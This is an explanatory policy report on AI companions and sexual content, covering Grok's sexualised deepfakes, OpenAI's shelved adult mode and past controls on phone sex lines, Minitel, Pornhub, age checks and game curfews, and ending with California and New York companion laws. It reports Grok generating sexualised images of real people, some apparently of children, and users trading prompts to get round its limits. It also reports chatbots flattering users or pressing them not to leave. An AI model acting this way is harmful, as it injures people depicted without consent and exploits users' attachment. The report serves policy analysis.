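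Users could now upload an ordinary photograph of someone and ask for a sexualised version. By January they were posting large numbers of these pictures on Elon Musk's social network X. Most showed women, and researchers warned that some appeared to show children. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that the victims also included celebrities and politicians.

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and other governments opened investigations. xAI responded by restricting image generation and editing to paying users. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that this "simply made that generation profitable". A paywall leaves a payment record, which might deter someone who fears prosecution, but the company also earns income from those who are not deterred.

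xAI said in January that it was stopping Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Jones alleges that users could still make sexualised images through Grok's separate app and website. He also alleges that the company was slow to act when users openly traded prompts for getting round its limits. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the platform.

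xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames users for the misuse of Grok. In July 2026 it sued a man who, it said, had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). The company told the Associated Press that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

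That does not answer Jones's main complaint that most major developers had already built products that could not make such images. He alleges that xAI, in its published instructions, told the model to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning a minor. Virginia and Oregon filed their lawsuits on 23 November 2026. These claims rely heavily on press investigations, and no court has yet tested them.

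In this case, the rules came before the feature. Virginia banned sharing faked sexual images of real people more than six years before xAI gave everyone access to Grok's image tools, and a federal law against publishing them passed in May 2025. But both laws were aimed mainly at people who share the images and sites that host them, and much less at a company whose software makes them on request. So the two states are suing xAI under consumer protection law, arguing that it misled customers about its safeguards.

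Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. At that rate, 200,000 proven violations would cost $500 million, about xAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, while 3,000 would cost $7.5 million. Whether the penalty is large enough to matter therefore depends on how a court counts violations.

The scandal had less to do with companionship than with sexual demand more broadly. Most of the people in the pictures were not customers and had no relationship with Grok. Ani's users may become too attached, but they chose to talk to it. Rules about attachment would do nothing for someone whose photograph a stranger has altered.

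### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI was considering erotica more than a year before xAI released Ani. In May 2024 it published the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and said it was exploring whether to allow such material in age-appropriate settings. By February 2025 it had reported that "many users and developers expressed support" for a grown-up mode, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*.

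The February version relaxed the rules on sexual and violent content, which OpenAI presented as a move away from "AI paternalism". *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that this version permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts. Two months later, TechCrunch found ChatGPT writing erotica for accounts registered to minors, and OpenAI said a bug was responsible.

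For the rest of 2025, Sam Altman defended positions that were hard to reconcile. In August he told a podcast he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, although one could "really juice growth or revenue". *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports both that remark and the announcement, two months later, of erotica for verified adults. Between the two, after the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his death, the company said it would train ChatGPT not to flirt with under-18s (Brandom, 2025, *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18*).

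The American Bazaar reports that Altman wrote in October that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health. He said this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems, and that the company could now relax the restrictions because it had better safety tools. Allowing a flirtatious chatbot but not an avatar is defensible, though both serve the same demand.

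OpenAI planned to release adult mode in December 2025. It then moved the date to early 2026, as Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reported, and in March it shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons, drawing on reporting by the Financial Times:

- Engineers struggled to get explicit writing out of models that OpenAI had trained to avoid it. When they used sexual material in training, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.
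- Advisers warned of unhealthy attachment. One said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".
- Some employees could not see how erotica served the company's mission.
- Some investors thought the feature offered a "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

The age check was another problem. OpenAI's system estimates whether a user is an adult and asks for proof only when it is unsure. The Next Web puts its error rate at about 10%, but mistaking a minor for an adult is more serious than the reverse, which the adult can fix by proving their age. At one point the system was mistaking about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT has around 100 million users under 18, so about 12 million of them could have reached the erotica. OpenAI could lower that number by requiring more certainty before it treats anyone as an adult, but more adults would then have to show identification.

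ChatGPT's adult mode still had no release date in September 2026, and the chatbot still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI's general terms are looser than those restrictions. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban sexual violence, intimate content made without consent, the sexualisation of anyone under 18 and underage sexual role-play, but contain no general ban on sexual writing for adults.

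OpenAI has meanwhile tightened its rules for teenagers. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), it tells the model to take extra care with romantic or sexualised role-play when the user is 13 to 17. In August 2026 it launched a teen version of ChatGPT that is barred from suggesting it has feelings for the user (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). This shows that OpenAI can turn the behaviour off. Elgan also takes it as an admission that the adult version is harmful by design, which is too strong, since societies routinely let adults take risks that they forbid to children.

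Seven weeks after the launch, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the protections and found that they were not working as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

OpenAI's adult mode is nonetheless the clearest case of a company delaying a feature until its safeguards are ready. The delay, now a year past the first release date, may owe as much to money as to caution. Winning every customer of the romantic and sexual apps in the app stores would have added about $326 million a year at the apps' early 2026 pace, or 2.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Including web-only services would raise the figure, but probably not enough to change an investor's mind.

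### Companies that stayed out

A week after Altman's announcement, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, told a conference that simulated erotica was "just not a service we're going to provide" and that other companies would build it, according to Fortune (2025).

Suleyman's refusal covered erotica but not companionship. He previously ran Inflection AI, which marketed its chatbot as more of a friend than a workplace helper. According to an earlier profile in Fortune (2025), he has described his work at Microsoft as building a companion that "really gets to know you". A user could become as attached to that companion as to Ani, though it would embarrass its maker less.

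Anthropic and Google both ban sexually explicit content but not romantic conversation as such. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits content such as depictions of sex acts, material about fetishes and "erotic chats", including in products that businesses build on Claude. It also prohibits manipulative techniques that impair people's decisions and deceptive ones meant to cause emotional harm, and it requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI. A companion that begs a user not to leave might break the rule on manipulation, but Anthropic would have to decide that case by case.

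Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* say that Gemini should not produce pornography or erotic content, with exceptions for educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. They also say that the model will sometimes break the guidelines. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) separately forbids users from generating content for pornography or sexual gratification and from facilitating non-consensual intimate imagery. Neither document mentions romance, though the Friend pendant, a companionship device, ran on Gemini.

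These companies have settled norms on sexual content but mostly leave attachment to judgement. One reason is probably that a reviewer can recognise a sex scene in a single reply, whereas dependence builds up over months of replies that each look harmless. Staying out of the companion market also costs these companies little, because their money comes largely from businesses, advertising and software. Claude's customers on OpenRouter hardly used it for role-play.

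### Did demand loosen the rules?

OpenAI openly cited user demand. The Model Spec passage about a grown-up mode gives user and developer wishes as the reason, and Altman complained in his October post that restrictions had spoiled the product for many people. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI had seen "a strong demand signal" and might be hoping to attract customers from services such as Replika.

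OpenAI did not cite competitors, and it cannot have got the idea from xAI, because it raised the question 14 months before Ani appeared. Ani may have brought the announcement forward. The February 2025 changes also loosened the rules on violence, which demand for intimacy cannot explain. They were part of a wider turn against refusals.

The evidence of competitive pressure is stronger at Meta, but it is second-hand. Zuckerberg reportedly told staff to make the chatbots as engaging as possible after more cautious versions had seemed boring, according to *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that he had told employees he missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. That remark appeals directly to competition, but the newspaper's sources were unnamed employees, and Meta disputed much of the account.

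xAI competed by refusing less than its rivals. Jones alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of users. If he is right, xAI was looking for any feature that would set Grok apart, and sexual content was one that its larger competitors had left alone.

Companies may also have overestimated the demand. Nolan cites a Harvard Business Review study that ranked companionship and therapy as the most common use of AI, though such conversations make up a tiny part of ChatGPT's traffic, according to OpenAI's logs. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a survey of 1,012 American adults in which nearly one in three reported an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot, but Elon University's larger survey found far fewer people using AI for romantic chat. The petition to bring back GPT-4o drew almost 6,000 signatures, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.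 Because devoted users complain loudly, complaints can make demand look larger than it is.

The same commercial pressure has made companies stricter when most of their customers want something else. OpenAI's investors objected to adult mode on commercial grounds, and the entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that it would drive away parents. Suleyman's remark that other companies would build erotica shows that competitors can make refusal easier, because nobody can accuse Microsoft of depriving adults of something they can get elsewhere. In these histories, companies tightened their rules in response to reporters, lawsuits, governments, advisers and investors, never because companion users asked them to.

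Demand for intimacy has loosened norms at some companies, but not across the whole industry. It had the most effect at companies that were trying to catch up, such as Meta and xAI, and the least at companies that risked losing other customers.

### Is the lag unusual?

The delay before the first law is ordinary for a consumer product. California's companion law took effect 40 months after Character.AI opened to the public. American shops began selling electronic cigarettes around 2007, and New Jersey banned sales to minors about three years later, in 2010. Federal regulation of electronic cigarettes did not begin until 2016, and the United States still has no federal law specific to AI companions.

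Legislators moved faster on AI companions than on social media, probably because they regretted leaving social media alone for so long. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006, and the first national social media ban for under-16s, in Australia, took effect 19 years later, in December 2025. Some rules did apply in the meantime, since privacy law for young children already existed when Facebook opened.

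AI companion products change faster than physical products do. An electronic cigarette sold in 2010 was much like one sold in 2008, so a law written for one would fit the other. xAI went from an animated girlfriend to "spicy" video to editing photographs of strangers in five months, while the median rule in the table took 30 months. Software companies can also reverse a change quickly. Meta rewrote its standards within days, and OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in less than a week. Makers of cigarettes or cars could not do that with products they had already sold.

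## Which controls on earlier adult and habit-forming media worked?

The first American law on phone sex came about a year after the first commercial lines opened in 1982, a much shorter delay than for AI companions. The courts did not settle which restrictions were lawful until 1991, and by the mid-1990s many sellers were reaching callers by other routes.

A good control changes what companies sell or what people use, is hard to evade, and places little burden on law-abiding adults. These tests are hard to apply because a fall in one company's traffic often means only that its customers went elsewhere.

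### Telephone sex lines

The 1983 law made it a crime to send obscene or indecent commercial messages by phone to anyone under 18. The US Constitution does not protect obscene material, but material that is only indecent is lawful for adults. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide what a sex line had to do to avoid prosecution.

The FCC needed three attempts to write a rule restricting children's access to phone sex lines that the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, would accept, according to that court's ruling in *Dial Information Services Corporation of New York v. Thornburgh* (1991). The first rule, in 1984, let the lines operate between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m., or at any hour if the caller paid by credit card. The court struck it down partly because the time limits kept adults from calling by day but still let children call at night. The second rule required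 a credit card or an access code, and the court rejected it because the FCC had not properly considered devices that block calls from a customer's own phone. In 1987 the FCC considered and rejected those devices but let companies scramble their messages as another option, and the court accepted that rule.

Congress then banned indecent commercial messages for adults too. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down that ban because it limited adults to conversations suitable for children. It let the ban on obscene messages stand.

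The law that replaced it worked through the telephone companies. A company that collected money for a sex line had to block the line unless the subscriber had asked for access in writing. A sex line that collected its own money could use credit cards, access codes or scrambling.

Phone sex companies sued, arguing that New York already had a less restrictive system, in which any customer could have the lines blocked for free. The Second Circuit noted that after more than two years, customers had blocked about 184,000 (4%) of the 4.6 million residential lines that could reach the adult numbers. Half of households did not know about the sex lines or did not know they could block them. Even if every request came from the half who did know, only about 8% of them had blocked the lines. Under the new law every line started out blocked, so parents who had never heard of phone sex did not have to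 do anything. The court upheld the law in 1991, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

Experts thought the law could kill the phone-sex business, which depended on impulse calls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1991). The revenue figures can't confirm this, because they conflict and don't separate sex lines from horoscopes and weather reports. The Los Angeles Times' *FTC Adopts Strict Rules for 900 Numbers* (1993) cites an estimate that revenue from all pay-per-call lines fell from $880 million in 1991 to $550 million in 1992. Marketplace's *Why don't we use 900 numbers anymore* (2021) reports that callers paid $3 billion in 1992, more than five times as much, and calls that year the peak. Phone sex was still a large business in 1996, so it survived in some form. Nobody seems to have counted children's calls before and after the law, though Congress wanted to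 reduce them.

The phone companies' billing decisions probably hurt sellers as much as the law did. The companies had to carry lawful calls but did not have to bill for them. AT&T stopped billing for sex lines in 1987 and Sprint never started, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MCI Will Stop Handling Billing for Phone Sex Lines*. When MCI also stopped, sellers had to turn to smaller carriers or collect the money themselves.

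Customers could also refuse to pay. Time's *Who Ever Said Talk Was Cheap* reported that some phone services lost as much as 30% of their revenue because phone companies forgave charges that customers blamed on their children. Schwartz (2002), in *AT&T bails out of 900 numbers*, gives AT&T's fees as 35 cents a minute plus 12% of the gross charges. A psychic who charged $4.99 a minute would have kept about $4.04 a minute. If 30% of callers refused to pay and AT&T still took its full fees, the psychic would have kept an average of about $2.54 a minute, more than a third less. One operator told Schwartz that callers often denied making the calls once their spouses had seen the bill.

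In 1993 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, added a rule covering all services sold through 900 numbers. Sellers had to state the price in advertisements and, on costlier calls, let the caller hang up before charges began. A companion rule from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made phone companies block 900 numbers on request and barred them from disconnecting customers who would not pay for those calls.

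Abuses on 900 numbers "almost disappeared", an FTC official said in 1998, and then reappeared on other numbers. The FTC's *Pay-per-Call Rule* (1998) reports that the National Consumers League, an advocacy group, received three times as many complaints about 800 numbers as about 900 numbers in 1996. Calls to 800 numbers were supposed to be free, so customers could not block them. Other sellers moved to foreign numbers, such as those in Niue and Guyana, and hid the price in an ordinary long-distance charge, so callers lost their right to dispute it.

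The FTC proposed extending its rule to these numbers in 1998 and withdrew the proposal 25 years later, after the market had disappeared. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Pursuant to the Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act* (2023) notes that people could often get the same services free online. The three big carriers dropped 900 numbers between 2004 and 2013.

These controls burdened lawful callers and sellers. An adult who wanted to call a sex line had to tell the phone company so in writing, which is awkward in a shared household. In the 1980s AT&T considered ending payments to every 900 service, including opinion polls and sports results, to get rid of the pornographic ones, according to Christianity Today's *AT&T Acts to End Phone-Sex Services*. When AT&T stopped billing for all 900 numbers in 2002, lines run for state lotteries and the Weather Channel lost billing along with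 the sex lines.

### Minitel's contracts and its uncollected tax

France controlled sexual services on Minitel mainly through contracts. France Télécom, the state telephone operator, handled the billing, so a service that lost its contract lost its income. The operator rewrote its standard contracts in 1987, partly to protect minors, according to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

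A January 1990 article in a France Télécom magazine, reproduced in Histel France's *Les sages du Minitel* (2025), describes how France Télécom controlled Minitel services. Each service had to show its price and the name of the company running it, and keep degrading images out of its advertisements. It also had to monitor its public areas constantly and remove unlawful messages, but private messages between two users counted as correspondence and were exempt. France Télécom sent a formal notice to a service that broke the rules. If the service ignored it, France Télécom consulted a committee of about fifteen people from the press, the industry and users' associations, and could then end the contract.

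The committee's secretary said that 5% of services caused problems and that fewer than 10% of formal notices were ignored. These are good results, but they come from the operator's own magazine. Most notices concerned advertising or a missing company name, which an inspector can check quickly. The contracts made the sex trade more orderly but not much smaller.

Even the advertising rules were sometimes broken. In *Minitel*, the deputy Jean-Paul Calloud complained in 1992 on behalf of family associations about illegally posted pictures of Minitel hostesses. The justice minister replied that France Télécom had ended the contracts of thirteen chat services since the previous December.

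France Télécom also earned money from the services it was policing. *Taxe sur les messageries pornographiques*, a parliamentary question by Bernadette Isaac-Sibille, put its income from sexual chat at about 480 million francs and from games at another 300 million. Together these made up 35% of the revenue of Télétel, the service behind Minitel, so sexual chat supplied about a fifth. An operator in that position has good reason to insist on tidy advertising but little reason to close the services.

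France's tax on pornographic services failed. Parliament created it in December 1989 and later raised the rate to 50% of what the services received from users. The tax did not apply to the operator's share, as the government confirmed in its reply to *Minitel* (Godfrain, 1990). In 1994 the Court of Auditors complained that the state had never collected the tax, and the deputy Pierre Bernard raised this finding with the budget minister in *Taxe sur les messageries pornographiques*.

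The tax failed largely because a minister had to list each taxable service by name in an official order, and companies could presumably open new services faster than a ministry could list them. According to the Assemblée nationale, the first order covered 28 services. A second, for 130 more, was reportedly awaiting signature when a deputy asked about it.

The tax also applied only to pornographic services that advertised, and France Télécom's contracts forbade such advertising, so a company that paid would have been admitting a breach of contract. Some deputies objected that taxing the services meant accepting them as legitimate, even though courts had found that some of them broke public morals laws.

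The tax remained law until January 2021, according to the Direction générale des finances publiques' *Taxe sur les services d'informations ou interactifs à caractère pornographique* (2021). Minitel had closed more than eight years earlier.

### Card networks and Pornhub

On 4 December 2020 the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos of child sexual abuse and rape on Pornhub, the world's largest pornography site. Four days later Pornhub announced that only verified users could upload. On 10 December Mastercard and Visa stopped processing payments on the site. On 14 December Pornhub removed every video from an unverified account, which cut its catalogue from about 13 million videos to about 4 million.

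Pornhub carried out its mass removal of videos only after the card networks stopped processing its payments. No law or court had changed the supply of online pornography so much so quickly. The card networks were not solely responsible, since Pornhub had announced its new upload rule before they acted, but that announcement covered only future uploads.

Viewers largely went elsewhere after Pornhub removed the videos. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) reports that a 2026 study by Madio and colleagues found the removal sent traffic to competing sites. A drop in illegal videos on Pornhub still benefits the people in them, but its size is hard to estimate because nobody published a count of how many removed videos were illegal. Many came from people who had simply never verified an account.

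The sanction hurt performers who had done nothing wrong more than it hurt Pornhub. Verified performers sold clips to fans through a Pornhub shop called Modelhub, and those sales depended on cards. Pornhub earned most of its money from advertising, which the card networks did not restrict at first. The networks did not return to Pornhub after the removal, though Visa soon resumed payments for the studio sites of Pornhub's parent company, which used professional actors.

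In 2021 Mastercard changed its general rules to require sites selling adult content to verify the age and identity of everyone shown, review material before publishing it and deal with complaints within seven business days. These rules were more precise than cutting off payments, because a site could comply and keep its payments. They still reached further than intended. In August 2021 OnlyFans, where performers sell subscriptions to fans, announced that it would ban explicit content and blamed its banks. After its performers protested, it reversed the decision within a week of the announcement. In July 2025, after pressure on its payment processors, the games shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including those that broke no rule.

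### Age checks on pornography sites

Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check ages in January 2023, and 24 other states followed. The sites' trade group challenged Texas's law, which covers sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025).

The *Paxton* ruling departed from the telephone cases, in which the government had to choose the least restrictive method that would work. Courts twice sent rules back to the FCC because it had not shown that they met this test. The majority held that the Texas law burdened adults only incidentally, so the state needed to show only that the law served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The dissenting justices wanted the stricter test. Under the majority's standard, a state does not have to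 prove that age checks work better than filters on children's devices.

Pornhub blocked visitors from 23 of the 25 states, so even adults willing to prove their age lost access. The next largest sites, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws, apparently because their owner is in the Czech Republic and would be hard for states to sue.

Early evidence on age-verification laws came from Google searches. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior*, by Lang and colleagues, found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied had fallen by 51% and searches for a rival that did not had risen by 48.1%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by 23.6%, according to Reason. The first two percentages don't show how much traffic moved to the rival, because they have different bases. If the first site had 100 searches and the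 rival 40, the first would lose 51 and the rival would gain 19.

Brown and colleagues have much better data, from a panel of about 550,000 American devices whose owners had agreed to let a research company record the sites they visited. The company knew where each owner lived, so a VPN could not hide a device's home state. Brown and colleagues compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in other states, from 16 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after.

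| For every 100 hours on the 25 largest adult sites before the closures | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | 50 |
| Stayed on sites that obeyed it, mostly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from sites that obeyed to sites that did not | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

The laws reduced use by about a tenth among adults, whom they did not target. Half of the time users spent was on sites that ignored the laws. On the sites that complied, users maintained 60% of their time by bypassing the block.

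The panel included nobody under 18, so any estimate of the effect on children is a guess. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44 and appeared to use VPNs more, which suggests that teenagers would evade the checks easily. But viewing fell more on desktop computers in homes with children than in homes without, which suggests the opposite. The panel also missed private browsing and was mostly desktop computers, while most people watch pornography on phones. Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from time spent on blocked sites.

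These results show that traffic figures can overstate a fall in use. A company that locates visitors by internet address would have missed the 30 hours that moved behind VPNs and reported a 40% fall in these states, when the real fall was 10%.

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites to use strong age checks, such as a face scan or a bank or credit card check. Pornhub complied and later said that its British traffic had fallen by 77%. The regulator, Ofcom, reported that visits to pornography sites overall fell by almost a third in the first three months. It also found that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the deadline to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then dropped to about 900,000 by November. Some of the fall in visits therefore came from people who still visited the sites but appeared to be in another country. Some VPN users had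 other reasons, since the same law put age checks on parts of social media.

Britain's law has a better chance of working than the American state laws, because a single regulator pursues foreign sites and can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. The ten most popular pornography sites had all introduced age checks by late 2025, whereas two of the three largest ignored the American laws. In December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS Group, which ran 18 sites, £1 million for inadequate checks. But companies that comply still lose visitors to those that don't, which Pornhub's owner gave as a reason for closing the site to new British users in February 2026.

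For adults, the main drawback of age checks is the risk of linking their identity to their sexual interests. Pornhub's owner said traffic fell by about 80% in Louisiana, where the site stayed open and checked ages through the state's digital identity app. Many of the lost visitors must have been adults who preferred another site to proving who they were. Their caution is reasonable. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers had accessed about 70,000 images of identity documents that users had sent to appeal decisions about their age.

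### Curfews on games

China and South Korea limited how long children could play video games, which is the closest of these controls to a rule on habitual use. From November 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Game companies checked ages through national identity numbers, so children could get around the curfew by using a parent's number. The curfew also didn't cover phone games, which soon became the most popular kind.

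Korean researchers found that the curfew had very small effects. One estimate put the extra sleep at about a minute and a half a night, and another study found that internet use dipped slightly in the first year and then recovered. In 2021 Microsoft made the Korean version of *Minecraft* available only to adults because it did not want to build a separate system for the curfew. South Korea abolished the curfew from January 2022 but kept a scheme that lets parents or children ask a game company to set limits.

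China went much further. In November 2019 it limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on holidays. From September 2021 it allowed them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. All players must register under their real names, and Tencent, the largest games company, has used face recognition to catch children playing on adults' accounts.

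The two main pieces of evidence appear to contradict each other. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed data from a company in the industry, covering more than seven billion hours of play on Chinese accounts, and found no meaningful fall in heavy play after the 2019 rules. Accounts became 1.14 times as likely to be played heavily in a given week.

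Neither Tencent's figures nor the study by Zendle and colleagues shows whether children played less. Tencent counted accounts registered to minors, so it missed children playing on adults' accounts. Zendle and colleagues could not tell children from adults, and had decided in advance to treat any change smaller than a doubling or halving as too small to matter. If minors made up about 6% of heavy players, the same as their share of Tencent's play time, stopping all of them would have lowered the total by only about 6%, far below that threshold.

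My best guess is that China's 2021 rules cut children's play substantially, because the limit was so tight and Tencent checked so aggressively, while the 2019 rules did less. I can't be more certain because only the game companies have data on children's real playing time, and they have to please the regulator. Enforcement required an identity check on every adult player in the country, which few democracies would accept for entertainment.

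### Did controls on intermediaries do better?

An intermediary is a firm that sellers depend on to reach or charge their customers, such as a phone company or card network. The table groups the controls by who had to follow them.

| Control | Bound | Change in supply or use | Main way round it | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written request for sex lines | Phone companies | Probably large on billed lines, but unmeasured | Toll-free and foreign numbers | Awkward request |
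| Minitel contracts | Phone company and services | Tidier advertising, little less sexual chat | Illegal posters | Low |
| Minitel tax | Services | None | No need, as nobody collected it | None |
| Card cut-off at Pornhub | Site, through card networks | Most videos removed | Free rival sites | Performers' income |
| American age checks | Sites | About 10% less viewing by adults | VPNs and sites that ignore the law | Loss of the site, or an identity check |
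| Korean curfew | Game companies | Almost none | Parents' identity numbers | Loss of some games |
| Chinese play limits | Game companies | Possibly large since 2021 | Adults' accounts | Identity checks for all |

Controls on intermediaries worked faster and reached more sellers at once. Mastercard and Visa acted within six days of a newspaper column, while Congress, the FCC and the courts spent eight years on phone-sex restrictions. A phone company could change the default for millions of homes, whereas voluntary blocking had reached only 4% of lines. Sellers that ignored distant state governments still had to comply with the firms that handled their payments.

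This advantage depends on the seller needing the intermediary. A free, ad-funded video site can operate without card payments, at least for a while, and viewers who left Pornhub had other free sites to go to. Subscription services depend much more on card payments, which is why OnlyFans considered banning explicit content, its main product.

The intermediary must also be willing to use its power. France Télécom had more power over Minitel's sex services than any card network has over a website, but used it mainly to control their posters, because it took a share of their earnings. The phone companies of Guyana and Niue helped American sex lines avoid US rules for the same reason. AT&T and the card networks were stricter because adult services embarrassed them and were only a small part of their business.

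Intermediaries that do act tend to treat lawful and unlawful adult businesses alike, since they gain little from telling them apart. In *Sable*, the courts protected phone sex callers from Congress, but callers had no such protection when AT&T stopped billing, and performers who lost their card payments had nobody to appeal to. The Minitel system, with its formal notices and outside committee, was fairer to sellers but changed what they sold less than the other systems did.

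Some legislators now want age checks done on phones. A phone would record its owner's age at setup and pass it to any adult site the owner visited, so a VPN would no longer help. Brown and colleagues think this could reduce evasion, but point out that users could still move to sites that ignore the signal. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If the 30 hours now hidden behind VPNs split as the other 20 did, half would stop and half would move to sites that don't comply with the law. Viewing would fall by 25 hours in every 100 instead of 10, and the 50 hours already on those sites would not change.

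## Are those controls working on AI companions?

California will use phone-based age checks for AI companions from 2027, and New York's strictest rules start the same year, so most laws written for companions have no results yet. The evidence so far comes from an Italian data protection order, lawsuits by families and states, and decisions companies made to avoid further orders and lawsuits.

### What California requires

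California's first AI companion law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to keep a protocol for conversations about suicide. For users they know to be minors, companies must also send a break reminder every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). A 15-year-old who chats for two and a half hours every evening would never see a reminder. Because these extra duties apply only to known minors, a company that never asks for ages has fewer duties than one that does.

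Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much longer law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, it grew partly out of a ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed and then paused after child-safety groups objected to bypassing the legislature.

SB 1119 requires a company to either determine each user's age or treat every user as a child, so companies no longer benefit from not asking. For apps, the phone or computer will supply an age bracket based on the age entered at set-up. When a chatbot runs in a web browser and no such signal exists, the company must make a reasonable determination itself. The state's proposed standard allows face scans, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a checkbox that says "I am over 18".

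The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets defaults for children that only a parent can change. Memory and push notifications are off, and use is limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, discouraging breaks, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Several of the chatbot replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye would break these rules if the user were a child.

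Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must write a risk assessment, but no regulator has to approve it. The assessment must summarise the company's tests for physical, financial, psychological, privacy and discrimination harms to children, explain the methods, and document how the company reduced the risks.

Independent auditors will check compliance by January 2029 and every two years thereafter, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's annualized revenue peaked at about $64 million, so it would have been exempt, as nearly every other companion company probably will be. The audits will therefore mostly cover general assistants that admit children, though they may also cover MiniMax, the maker of Talkie, if its revenue keeps growing.

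The bill became weaker in the legislature. Earlier versions in CalMatters' legislative history included punitive damages, a yearly public report on the audits, and a duty to avoid unreasonable risk, none of which are in the final law. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill unless amended, though their letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), called it an important step in the right direction.

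| | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027, with most duties from July 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who gets a child's protections | Users the company knows are minors | Everyone, unless the company determines ages | Everyone the company has not checked and found to be an adult |
| Memory | No rule | Off by default, with an exception for ages 16 and 17 if the company adds safeguards | No use of personal or health details from earlier sessions |
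| Time | Reminder every three hours | One hour a session, two hours a day | No limit |
| Outside scrutiny | Reports to the state health department | Audits of large companies | None required |
| Penalties | Private suits | Up to $5,000 per child for negligence and $15,000 if intentional, plus private suits for actual harm | Up to $25,000 per violation |

### New York's twelve banned features

New York already had a companion law, in force since November 2025, that requires disclosures and a suicide protocol. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter one, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve features that companies may not offer to minors:

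1. Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or capable of human emotions, including as a fictional character.
2. Claiming or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them.
3. Presenting replies as the chatbot's personal opinions or as emotional appeals.
4. Flattery or sycophancy.
5. Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions.
6. Using what the user disclosed about their health, well-being or personal matters more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session.
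7. Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, unfeeling nature.
8. Any other feature simulating companionship, or deceiving minors, that the attorney general adds by regulation.
9. Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or excessive drug and alcohol use.
10. Encouraging secrecy, isolation, or avoidance of professionals and trusted adults.
11. Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails.
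12. Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

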